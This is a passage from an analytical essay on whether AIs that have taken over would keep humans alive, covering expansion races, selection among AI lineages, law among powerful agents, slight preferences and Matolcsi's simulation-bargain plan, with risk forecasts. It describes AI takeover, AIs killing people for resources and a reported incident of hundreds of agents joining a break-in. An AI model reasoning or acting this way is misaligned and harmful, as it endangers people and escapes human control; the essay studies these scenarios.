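Separation is easiest while there is still empty space to move into. Growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies a population by about $10^{43}$ in 10,000 years. If the population expands in all directions at nearly the speed of light, the volume it reaches grows only with the cube of time. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000, that volume grows a thousandfold, while the population would have to grow by a factor of about $10^{39}$ to maintain 1 per cent annual growth.

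The volume grows by about $3/t$ a year, where $t$ is the number of years since the expansion began. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, the volume per head starts to shrink after about 300 years, and by year 1,000 it is about a twenty-ninth of its peak. Slower population growth delays the peak, but a population growing at any constant rate eventually grows faster than the volume, which increases only as the cube of time.

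Energy use would reach its limits even sooner than this suggests. The table starts from the world's present energy use of $2\times10^{13}$ watts and shows when steady growth would reach each supply.

| Supply | Watts | Years at 1% growth a year | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | $1.7\times10^{17}$ | 900 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | $3.8\times10^{26}$ | 3,100 | 44 |
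| The galaxy's starlight | $10^{37}$ | 5,500 | 79 |
| Starlight of the reachable universe | $4\times10^{46}$ | 7,700 | 111 |

If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would equal all the starlight in the reachable universe after 7,700 years. In that time, light would cross less than a tenth of the Milky Way, so growth has to slow long before then. If it slows because the population runs short of resources, they are no longer abundant and Tilman's rule applies again.

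The Earth is badly placed for this because the expansion began there. The Solar System fills up first, while new resources appear only at the edge of the expansion, thousands of light-years away. The Earth's sunlight would matter little to a single owner of many stars, but a crowded population around one star could use it to run over 50 trillion more one-kilowatt machines, even if only a third of it became useful power.

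Human history partly supports the idea that populations grow to use up new supplies. Feng and Li point out that the human population rose from 3 billion in the 1960s to 8 billion in 2023, as high-yield grains, fertiliser and irrigation provided more food. But the growth rate has more than halved since the late 1960s even though there is more food per person, so starvation isn't why people stopped having large families.

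### Agents that plan their numbers

Ecological models assume that a population grows whenever its resources allow, but this isn't true of people who choose how many children to have, and it needn't be true of an AI that chooses how many machines to build. Feng and Li see birth control as a hopeful way for human numbers to fall without disaster.

A single agent that controls all its machines could stop building more at any point. If its goal could be fully satisfied, it would probably stop once that goal was secure. If it always wanted more, it would keep building until one more machine would use more resources than it brought in, which is roughly where an unplanned population also stops growing. Planning therefore protects weaker agents only if the planner has a reason to stop before that point.

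The models also treat burdens as fixed, but a planner could reduce them. The lamps in the Tibetan plots kept short plants alive beneath tall grass, and an agent with a Dyson swarm could similarly light a darkened Earth with about a billionth of the Sun's output. The models leave out deliberate killing too, although a planner that saw people as a threat could kill them long before they ran short of resources.

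If many independent agents share the resources, each of them has to show restraint. Those that keep multiplying will make up a growing share of the population, and natural selection may then favour whatever conduct helps them multiply. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this process for AI systems and people. If one machine in a thousand copied itself, and its kind grew by 1 per cent a year while the number of other machines stayed constant, its kind would outnumber the rest after about 700 years.

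## Rivalry among several powerful agents

A single agent that controls everything can wait a month for the sake of weaker agents and lose only about $1.5\times10^{-11}$ of the universe it could ever reach. An agent with rivals loses far more, because they keep growing while it waits. If capacity doubles every year, an agent that pauses for a month falls behind by

$$1 - 2^{-1/12} \approx 0.056,$$

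or nearly 6 per cent. The civilisation as a whole hardly notices this, since the rivals pick up whatever the slower agent fails to claim.

### What a pause costs a competitor

The loss depends on how fast the rivals are growing.

| Time for capacity to double | Behind after a two-day pause | Behind after a one-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| One month | 4.5% | 50% |
| One week | 18% | 95% |

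Paul Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He points out that going a couple of days faster gains society as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but can give one party a much larger share. Two days matter a great deal if industry doubles every week, but if it doubles once a year, they matter only if a very slight lead decides a war.

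Nate Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Fast growth would shorten the rivalry. If AIs doubled in size every week, one with a month's lead would be about twenty times as large as its rival. But fast growth would also make each day of delay set an AI back further, so even a brief contest could leave no AI willing to wait for anyone.

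A simple game shows how much stronger a preference for human survival has to be when there are rivals. Suppose two equal AIs will divide everything in proportion to their capacity, which doubles yearly, and that people survive only if both AIs pause for a month to keep the Earth habitable. An AI that pauses alone gets 48.6 per cent of everything instead of 50, and its rival gets 51.4. Each AI will therefore pause only if it values human survival at more than 1.4 per cent of all resources. A single owner of everything would pause if it valued human survival at a billionth of that. Even AIs that care enough to pause must each trust the other to do the same.

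If the two could commit to pausing together, each would lose less than a hundred-billionth of the total, so this is a commitment problem like those Fearon describes. Redwood Research argues that small motives to keep people alive fail if AIs in a massive industrial race can't coordinate and any one AI that tried to spare people would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. It guesses that the combined chance of races, impatience or error defeating these motives is about 20 per cent.

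The second condition might not hold for long. One AI could keep everybody alive in shelters without help from its rivals, if they left the shelters alone. Feeding and powering 8 billion people this way takes about $10^{14}$ watts, five times the world's present energy use, so no AI could supply it at the start. After six doublings of the world's energy use, it would take about 8 per cent of the total, and after twelve or thirteen, less than 0.1 per cent. The race is therefore most dangerous to people in its first decade or so. After that, they could hope only for shelters, because the unrestrained rivals would have overheated the planet by then.

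Redwood notes that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, for instance from a pandemic. If each AI independently had a 5 per cent chance of benefiting, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one in a group of twenty would.

### Colonists selected for speed

A race can also continue after the Solar System is full. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who spread from star to star by launching "seeds". A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star with useful planets, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first owns it. He also assumes that colonists have varied values, that each colony acts on its own, and that the process runs long enough for selection to determine who is at the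 front.

Under these assumptions, the colonists at the front are those with the highest average speed they can sustain. Suppose every hop is 10 light-years and takes 20 years at half the speed of light, and that a colony stays 20 years at each oasis before launching. It advances at

$$\frac{10}{20+20} = 0.25$$

light-years a year. A colony that takes two years longer at each stop, because it works around whatever lives there, advances at 0.238. When the faster colonists have gone 100,000 light-years, about the width of the galaxy, the slower ones are nearly 5,000 light-years behind and find an owner at every good oasis.

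Speed uses up resources. If $R$ is what a colony has gathered by the time it launches, $C$ the resources needed for each seed, and $A$ the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight, a colony has on average

$$G = \frac{R}{C \times A}$$

surviving offspring. At the front, $G$ is exactly 1. If it were higher, some colonists could launch earlier or fly further, have slightly fewer offspring and pull ahead. The front-runners therefore turn everything they gather into seeds, and all but one of each colony's seeds die on the way. If the danger is the same for every light-year, halving it reduces $A$ to its square root. Where one plain seed in a million survives, one in a thousand survives if it is twice as tough, so a colony gains by spending up to a thousand times as much on each seed.

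Hanson compares the resulting wave of colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists take whatever supports rapid growth and leave whatever would take too long to be useful. Those who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they chase the front instead of settling down. Hanson thinks that capturing most of a star's light would take too long to be worthwhile, and that a few oases would escape altogether. He offers this as a reason why nearby stars look untouched. One survey of 230 Sun-like stars found no sign that anything was intercepting even one per cent of any star's light, but this would also be true if colonization had never begun.

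A weaker people's prospects depend heavily on which resources the first colonists use up. Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm takes only 31 years to build, so sunlight may be easier to exploit than Hanson supposed. People on the planet where the first colonists grow are also worse placed than those in a poor system that the colonists pass over. Even that system may not stay untouched, since Hanson admits that slower colonists with other preferences might follow and live on what the first ones left.

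Selection also requires many generations. Crossing the galaxy in hops of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-distance settlement, which involves few generations and requires limited resources. An agent that followed Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour plan and sent probes straight to every reachable galaxy could leave nearly all the resources behind it unused.

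The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) compares two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time, to assess how large an advantage comes from caring only about expansion. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If launching takes six hours of sunlight, the Eudaimonians can launch everything first and look after people afterwards, with almost no loss to their expansion. They lose heavily only if caring for people delays the launch. If whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps all of it, and both civilisations' probes travel at the same speed, a civilisation that launches a month late could lose every galaxy that both can reach.

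Hanson doesn't treat the burning as inevitable. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that whether our descendants strip their surroundings depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales living things have competed with little coordination.

### When selection favours helping humans

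Competition doesn't always select against helpfulness. Lo and Zhao model AI lineages, such as families of models with the same training and infrastructure. Each copy is either aligned, meaning it spends part of its resources on a service to humans, or self-directed, meaning it spends everything on making more copies. Selection favours the lineages that grow fastest over many generations, each a cycle of training and deployment, and the copies don't reason about human welfare.

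Helping humanity gives aligned AI lineages an advantage over self-directed ones only if humans reward the aligned lineages in particular. If aligned copies make people richer and people then build more data centres for everyone, a self-directed lineage gets the same benefit without contributing.

In the model, AIs can benefit from having helped people when a failure occurs. Copies that share software and hardware can all break down at once, and people may choose to restore the ones that have helped them. Suppose such a failure strikes in one generation out of fifty, helping takes a tenth of a copy's resources, people restore only the copies that help, and AIs can't restore themselves. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. A lineage that always helps gives up a tenth of its growth in every normal generation. The lineage that does best over the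 long run has a fifth of its copies helping, as insurance against failures.

When people reward helpfulness only through restoration, the share of aligned copies that selection favours is

$$f = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-a) + h}{2a-1},$$

or zero if this is negative and one if it is above one. Here $p$ is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, $c$ is the share of its resources that a copy spends on helping, $a$ is how accurately people tell aligned from self-directed copies (0.5 is no better than guessing), and $h$ is the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of what people can do for them. The table uses $p = 0.02$ and $c = 0.1$, as in the example.

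| Human accuracy | AIs can't restore themselves | A tenth as well as humans can | A fifth as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people are less than about 86 per cent accurate, selection favours no helping, even among AIs that depend entirely on people. Selection also favours no helping once AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, even if people never make a mistake, so helping can vanish long before AIs are independent. If lineages can put resources into either helping or self-repair, selection favours whichever brings more recovery for the same resources, and helping stops all at once when self-repair brings more.

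Abundance alone can push AIs over the second threshold. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoring, each copy gets a smaller share of their effort as copies multiply. Suppose each copy can restore itself one per cent as well as people can restore it today. Once there are about twenty times as many copies, the human share is so small that selection favours not helping, even if human judgement is perfect. If the number of copies doubles every year, this takes a little over four years. The loss of helping is permanent if AIs can keep growing without people.

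People may also stop checking whether AIs are helpful or selfish. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result. Lo and Zhao find that if the benefit is shared equally, people who don't check replace those who do, until nobody checks. In the example, if checkers never made mistakes and everyone else guessed, at least 71 per cent of people would have to be checkers for selection to favour any helping. Even when checkers get some extra benefit, checking spreads only if enough people already do it. Institutions might make everyone contribute to checking, but the model doesn't include them.

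Even if AIs give people some help, it may not be enough for people to survive. In the model, aligned copies help the human population grow and self-directed ones shrink it, and both effects increase as AIs come to outnumber people. If there is no limit to this influence and the two effects are equally strong, at least half of all copies must be aligned for people to survive. In the example, selection favours an aligned share of at most 20 per cent, which would be enough only if each aligned copy did more than four times as much good as each self-directed copy did harm. If it did less, and AIs could outgrow people unaided, humanity would die out even though the machines still spent part of their time helping it.

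In the model, AIs that can't restore themselves at all never drive humanity to extinction. As the human population declines, people can restore fewer AIs, so the next failures shrink the AI population and the human population recovers. If AIs can partly repair themselves, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 random sequences of failures from the same starting point. In 52 per cent of them, the human population grew quickly enough within ten human generations to keep AIs helpful. One such run had five failures in the first human generation, which gave people time to grow in number, while a run that ended in human extinction had only one.

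Nobody has measured the quantities in this model, and Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. They assume that copies in a lineage act independently. If all the copies acted as one, the lineage couldn't insure itself by having a fifth of them help, and selection would favour either always helping or never helping. AI agents can clearly act together, since Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 incident in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a single break-in. AIs that planned ahead might also invest in self-repair long before selection favoured it.

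### Rules that powerful agents make for one another

Weak agents could also be safer among several powerful ones, if the powerful agree on rules to protect themselves from each other and those rules also cover the weak. In *Prefer Law to Values*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs neighbours who respect property. If the robots apply the same law to people that they use among themselves, he thinks people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time, whatever the robots value.

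*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why strong agents might keep such a law. Where no agent is stronger than all the others combined, the strongest coalition can rob the rest, but its members may be left out of the next one. Under law, everyone commits in advance to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to break the commitment must secretly win over a majority, and each agent approached may report the plot. If each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, a plotter among three equal agents needs only one ally and stays undetected 99 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 agents, the plotter needs about 500 allies, and the chance that none of them reports the plot is 0.7 per cent.

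The essay's other reason is that a group that has robbed one minority may rob another. Guive makes the same argument about Alaska, whose wealth outside federal property is roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, gaining about $3,000 per resident. But everyone would then fear being next and would work and invest less.

Precedent protects people better the less they own. Suppose people own a share $h$ of everything and equal AIs own the rest. If the AIs can seize the human share without a fight, each AI's holdings grow from $1-h$ to 1, where 1 is the total divided by the number of AIs. If the precedent also adds a chance $q$ that the AI will later lose everything, it is left with $1-q$ on average, so the seizure is worthwhile only if $q$ is smaller than $h$. People who owned half of everything would need $q$ to be at least 50 per cent. If they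 owned only the Earth's share of the Sun's output, a $q$ of one in two billion would protect them. Abundance thus gives even indifferent agents a reason to spare people, provided the precedent makes those agents expect some added risk to themselves.

This reason disappears if AIs can draw a line that leaves only people unprotected. Robbing humans would then look like a special case and wouldn't make anyone else less safe. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore warns against separate laws for humans and AIs, and expresses hope for a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures that would blur the line. European settlers in America drew such a line, keeping strict property law among themselves while they took Native American land. Moving AI industry into space would reduce competition for living space, but would also make the line between the human and AI economies much clearer.

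The rule of law also requires many separate powers. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, objects that one AI might get far enough ahead to rule alone, or that several might build a single successor to pursue their combined goals, or merge their minds to avoid the losses of competing. A merger would end both the competition and the need for law. People's survival would then depend on whether any of the merging AIs had a preference for it, though without rivals even a very slight preference might be enough.

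Even a law that covers people protects only what they own. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, describes a future in which AIs do all the work and people live on income from land or companies. The host asks what people would own, since they could no longer own the AIs. Hanson answers a similar worry in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also on Overcoming Bias. He notes that interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings now could keep many descendants alive if their property stays secure. They would need little, because a permanent right to a trillionth of the Sun's output would feed and power 8 billion people. But someone with no savings would have no such right, and property law alone wouldn't stop them from starving.

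### Meeting a stronger party

An agent with no equals nearby might still keep such rules in case it one day meets something stronger. In Slate Star Codex's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), two superintelligences agree, before either knows which is stronger, that the stronger one will protect the other's values as long as that isn't too inconvenient.

The bargain can be worthwhile even if such a meeting is unlikely. An agent with one star would give up only $1.3\times10^{-9}$ of its output to provide the Earth with full artificial daylight. If it would otherwise lose everything to a stronger party, sparing people is worthwhile when it raises the agent's own chance of being spared by more than about one in a billion. However, the stronger party would have to find out how the agent had treated people, or spare weaker parties for reasons of its own. It might also protect only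 those who own at least a star. That rule would suit an agent with one star, which could follow it and still kill everyone on Earth.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that norms of this kind may already exist, set by the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have the most influence over the universe as a whole. He thinks we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them. He guesses that one such norm is not to harm local examples of things the host probably cares about. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens want and how similarly they think.

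Even if such norms exist, they might not favour people. Bostrom himself warns that it may be wrong and unwise to care only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth. A host that valued minds in general might be content if an AI replaced humanity with a larger number of other happy beings.

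## Small reasons to spare: mild preferences, information and outside payment

An agent with no rivals, no use for human work and nothing to fear from a fight may still spare people because it puts some value on their survival (the $V$ in the ledger above). It might value their survival out of kindness, because it wants to study them, or because it expects somebody else to pay for keeping them.

### How slight a preference would be enough

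In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano estimated that an AI might gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans, and compared this with what people spend on minor aims. A trillionth of the world economy's annual output is about $100. Societies spend much more than that each year on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, as people's are, and sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He could accept odds as low as 50 per cent that it would care, but not 10 per cent.

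The comparison with human spending is weaker than it looks, because most of that money comes from people who care a lot. A fan who spends $100 on a fictional character gives up a noticeable part of a month's income, which is far more than a trillionth. Humanity pursues many minor aims because each of them is a major aim for somebody. A population of AIs with varied values might do the same, but a single AI would have to act on an aim that was minor to it. Redwood Research observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of what they do, though it thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to do so.

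Slight preferences can also count against people. An AI might mildly dislike humans, or want the Earth in particular for a giant data centre. Christiano's figures don't show whether an AI's slight preferences will favour humans or go against them.

### Whether the AI would care about people as they are

Soares answers that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, if the caring has to survive after the AI has become as capable as it can and has thought over what it wants. He refers readers to two older ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and the fragility of value, the worry that a goal that leaves out one part of what people care about may produce a worthless future.

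An AI that cares slightly about humans might also produce only the improved imitation of humanity that Soares expects. He compares the AI to humans who set out to preserve nature but change it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals or adjusting landscapes to their own taste. A commenter on his post adds that satisfying a preference for "something about humans" may involve keeping people alive and well while an AI is weak, but no longer do so once the AI can satisfy its preferences very thoroughly.

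Energy gives the AI a reason to replace people in this way. On the figures used earlier, keeping a person in a shelter with food grown under lamps takes about 38 kilowatts of sunlight. A digital mind that ran on as little power as a human brain would take about 60 watts of sunlight. If the AI wanted as many human-like minds as possible, it could run about 600 digital ones in place of each living person.

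People are safe from this only if the AI cares about the particular people who are alive. Redwood Research thinks AIs are unlikely to want to harm humans, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably endorse something less specific than a wish about the humans now living. The same reasoning counts against an AI wanting to be kind to those humans, which Redwood's more hopeful estimates depend on. Still, human survival requires much less of an AI's values than a good future does. An AI could share almost none of people's values and still dislike killing them, just as someone can refuse to kill a neighbour without wanting anything the neighbour wants.

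### From slight caring to a slight share

Some agents that care a billionth as much about people as about everything else would give people a billionth of their resources, but others would give them nothing.

Let $w$ be the weight an agent puts on human life and $1-w$ the weight on all its other aims, and let $x$ be the share of its resources that it gives to people. If each aim has diminishing returns of the logarithmic kind, the agent maximises

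$$w\ln x + (1-w)\ln(1-x),$$

which is greatest when $x = w$. It sets aside a fixed share for every aim, however small. An agent that adds everything up linearly maximises

$$wx + (1-w)(1-x)$$

instead. Whenever $w$ is below one half, each unit of resources does more for the other aims than it would do for people, so the agent gives people nothing.

| Weight on human life | What people get from the fixed-share agent if it owns the Sun's output | What they get from the linear agent |
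|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 per cent of the Sun's output | Everything |
| $10^{-3}$ | A plain moving hole in the swarm, 70 times over | Nothing |
| $10^{-6}$ | Full artificial daylight for the Earth, 770 times over | Nothing |
| $10^{-9}$ | Food and power for 8 billion people, over 1,000 times over | Nothing |
| $10^{-13}$ | Food and power for 1 billion people | Nothing |

The linear agent in the table values resources that go to people, not people's lives as such. An agent that values each life can act very differently, because keeping a person alive takes a limited amount of resources. If it values a life as much as the paperclips it could make with 40 kilowatts of sunlight, it keeps everyone alive in shelters, which takes only 38 kilowatts per person. If it values a life at 30 kilowatts, it keeps nobody alive. The agent would have to value each person at about 60 million watts to light the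 whole Earth artificially for their sake, and at about 670 billion watts to leave a plain moving hole.

One reader of the Redwood Research notes gives an example of such an agent. It loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself, but only 10 for each star it lets people use. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing them. But it would never give people a star to live on, because it would score 990 points more by using the star itself. People would get only what they needed to stay alive and, in the reader's words, "plausibly happy". The reader thinks an AI with this kind of utility function is only about 1 per cent likely, because designers who could make an AI care about humans as such would probably have prevented the takeover.

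Christiano's argument works for a fixed-share agent even if the agent cares extremely little about people. It works for a linear agent only if the agent values lives specifically and values each one above a certain threshold. A fixed-share agent might still overlook people if it ignored every aim with a weight below, say, one in a million. Redwood Research considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would slightly want to keep humans alive, know that it wants this, and never act on it.

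### What an agent could learn from people

A commenter on Soares's post objected that he leaves out the scientific value humans might have. A superintelligence may never have seen another civilisation, in which case people would be its only evidence of how evolved minds think and organise themselves. That evidence could be useful if it expects to meet aliens.

An agent that can learn from people has a reason to study them, but probably not to keep them forever. Suppose that what it learns in the first year is worth a billionth of the Sun's output for that year, and that each later year teaches it 10 per cent less than the one before. Keeping 8 billion people in shelters takes $8\times10^{-13}$ of the Sun's output. After about 68 years, what the agent learns in a year would be worth less than the energy used to keep them.

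A more lasting reason to spare people is that killing them can't be undone, while an agent that spares them can still kill them later. Suppose an agent sees a one in a million chance that it will someday discover that people are worth a thousandth of everything it will ever have. Keeping that option open is worth a billionth of that total, nearly 70 times what a patient agent loses from a month's delay. This reason applies even to an agent that is indifferent to people now, as long as it accepts that it might have missed a reason to value them.

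Waiting is risky, however, if people might use the time to build a rival. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything to such a rival would cancel the value of the option.

Stored records are also a serious substitute for living people. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. If ten bytes are enough to describe each one, a record of everybody's brain would take $8\times10^{24}$ bytes. Today's memory cards hold a trillion bytes in a quarter of a gram, so the cards needed would weigh about 2 million tonnes, or a five-hundredth of an asteroid one kilometre across. Nobody has yet recorded a whole human brain in that detail, and the connections may not be all that matters. But if the agent were 99 per cent sure that it could restore people from its records, the value of keeping them alive as well would fall to a hundredth of the earlier figure, or $10^{-11}$ of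 its resources, which is less than it would lose from a month's delay.

A commenter on Matolcsi's proposal, described below, imagines an AI that makes quick brain scans, uses the planet as it likes and revives humanity a few years later. Whether that counts as survival depends on the definitions discussed earlier. Records are much less useful for learning how a living society would develop, but an agent with good enough records could run copies and watch them.

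### Buyers among the stars

The agent might also keep people, or records of them, to sell. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save human brain-states and trade them to aliens it met later, but he doesn't think people have this in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone. Another commenter on his post asks why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo. The commenter suggests that there may be many alien civilisations, so some of them could care even if the average one didn't.

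Only an extremely patient agent would keep anything for such a sale, because it would be so far in the future. Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since they would otherwise have reached the Earth already. If they and the AI set out towards each other today at nearly the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. An agent with a discount rate of only 0.001 per cent a year would value a payment then at less than $10^{-200}$ times the same payment now.

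A patient agent would need a good reason to keep people alive instead of storing records of them. If keeping them alive delayed it by a month, it would lose about a quarter of a galaxy. If it saw a 1 per cent chance that alien buyers would pay more for living people than for records, the extra payment would have to be worth at least 25 galaxies. The aliens would also have to want humans in particular, which the reader who invented the agent with stars and points thinks is the main difficulty. The loss of humanity would have to sadden the aliens in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. The reader puts the chance that an AI would spare people because of aliens, including aliens it never meets, at 5 to 10 per cent.

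Outside payment could also make things worse. Redwood Research mentions that someone might pay an AI to harm people as a threat against whoever cares about them, though it considers this unlikely.

### Deals between parties that never meet

Acausal trade is a deal between parties that never interact but can predict each other. Each does something for the other only because it expects the other to do the same. Christiano thinks such arguments are strong when the amounts involved are small. He mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, so if it considers their wishes, it can expect them to consider its own. Soares says this has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely.

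David Matolcsi (2024) turns the idea into a concrete plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals and spreads through a large part of the universe, people would then spend a small share of their resources simulating civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations would be good enough to fool a young AI that has just become able to take over its world. If computers can't manage this, people could use real planets under a false sky.

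When an AI takes over in one of the simulations, the simulation's makers watch what it does. They give it ten planets in the real universe if it prevents anyone from building other dangerous AIs, leaves the humans unharmed, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that harms the humans gets, at best, a computer to run on.

Now suppose that an AI takes over the real Earth but can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Sparing the Earth loses it one planet if the Earth is real and gains it ten if the Earth is simulated. It therefore binds itself to spare people, and the promise remains in force even after it has spread so far that it no longer believes anyone is simulating it. A more mature AI might be able to see through the simulation, so the plan rewards only AIs that bind themselves before then. Matolcsi admits that an AI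 might find it hard to change its own goals reliably, but he expects it to need that skill anyway before it builds smarter successors.

Matolcsi would also reduce the payment of ten planets in proportion to the number of humans killed in the takeover, but would still pay two planets if the AI left a small population alive and free. He accepts that this wouldn't stop an AI from killing a great many people if that helped it take over, because the whole universe would be at stake.

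### Whether humanity could afford the price

Soares objects that the simulations add nothing. An AI that cares about the real universe compares the total number of paperclips under each policy. Its choice depends on how much surviving humans would give in return and how likely they are to exist, not on the number of simulated copies of itself. An AI that cared only about its own experiences might be swayed by the number of copies, but Soares thinks it would see the plan as a threat and ignore it. Matolcsi accepts the first argument for an ideally rational AI, but would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over might not reason that way. He denies that the plan is a threat, because even an AI that refused the deal would be no worse off for having existed.

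Without the simulations, the deal is easy to state. Let $p$ be the share of worlds in which humanity succeeds, $s$ the share of their resources that people there pay, and $c$ the share that an AI loses in the other worlds by sparing people. If the AI values resources linearly, it accepts when

$$p\,s \;\ge\; (1-p)\,c.$$

An offer of ten planets for one is therefore enough if humanity succeeds in more than 1 in 11 worlds. Given the losses calculated earlier, people would have to hand over the following shares of the reachable universe.

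| Worlds where humanity succeeds | Payment for leaving the Sun alone | Payment for a month's delay | Payment for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $9\times10^{-20}$ | $1.4\times10^{-10}$ | $1.6\times10^{-9}$ |
| 1 in 100 | $10^{-18}$ | $1.5\times10^{-9}$ | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ |
| 1 in a million | $10^{-14}$ | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | $1.8\times10^{-4}$ |
| 1 in 10 billion | $10^{-10}$ | 15 per cent | More than everything |
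| 1 in $2^{75}$ | More than everything | More than everything | More than everything |

Matolcsi thinks people could easily raise one part in ten million, because so many don't want their friends and families to die. That would be enough for a year's delay if humanity succeeded in at least one world in about 550.

The last row is Soares's main objection. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches, and each possible outcome happens in some branch. Someone can give humanity a 50 per cent chance of success without believing that half of the branches succeed, because the problem may be so easy that nearly every branch solves it or so hard that nearly every branch fails. If a failed branch was 75 coin tosses away from success, about one branch in $4\times10^{22}$ survives, and its people couldn't buy a single star for the rest with everything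 they had.

Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that the outcome is so fixed. A commenter supports him by arguing that quantum chance affects who is born, and that one researcher's work might plausibly change the odds of success by one in ten billion. If so, far more than one in $2^{75}$ of the branches stemming from a few decades ago should survive. Soares agrees that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough if they came 50 years before the end, since they could produce a different population. But people in branches that split off so long ago would have vast numbers of other doomed worlds to care about, and less reason to care about this one. The table also shows that even one success in ten billion is too rare to compensate for a year's delay.

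The people offering payment would also face competition. Soares points out that failed worlds would produce AIs with all sorts of goals, and that an AI elsewhere might offer to make paperclips in return for staples. Another commenter notes that a victorious AI could run simulations in which ruthless young AIs do well. Matolcsi answers that delivering rewards is harder than running simulations, and that an AI with linear utility would have no reason to outbid people willing to give several planets for one.

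The people who make the promise may not keep it. Once humanity has survived, nobody will need rescuing, and ten planets may seem too much to give for one. One commenter compares the plan to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well honour such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. If an AI thought there was a 50 per cent chance that people would keep the promise, the offer of ten planets for one would work only if humanity succeeded in at least one world in six.

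The deal creates no extra resources. Matolcsi accepts that people who think twice as much space is worth twice as much would lose by giving up ten planets to save one. The deal suits people who care strongly about survival and have little use for more planets. It moves some of the benefit from worlds that succeed to worlds that fail, so it can do little if success is extremely rare.

After discussing a bet with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew one of his objections. He had argued that survivors could never work out which doomed civilisations had existed, and would waste most of their payments on imaginary ones. He now accepts that they could watch for real aliens nearby that were about to lose control of an AI. But he thinks the plan then amounts to selling people to aliens, who wouldn't need to use a simulation. He no longer thinks that only a vanishingly small share of aliens would buy people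 to honour a bargain. He expects many others to buy people on a whim, so he thinks those people's future is more likely to be strange than pleasant.

### Forecasts

Several people have quantified these considerations. Their estimates are judgements, since nobody has observed a takeover or measured a superintelligence's preferences.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes for Redwood Research, thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared about humans or because somebody paid them. He puts the chance that such a motive exists and is enough at around 70 per cent, after allowing for the 20 per cent chance, mentioned earlier, that it isn't enough. He also allows for a 30 per cent chance that the motive is large, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, and some chance that the AIs don't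 want to expand quickly. Taking all this into account, he estimates about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills most people and a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

He estimates that AIs that actively want people dead add about 4 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and that killing during the takeover adds about 5, bringing the total to roughly 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. Overall, he therefore expects half of all people to die.

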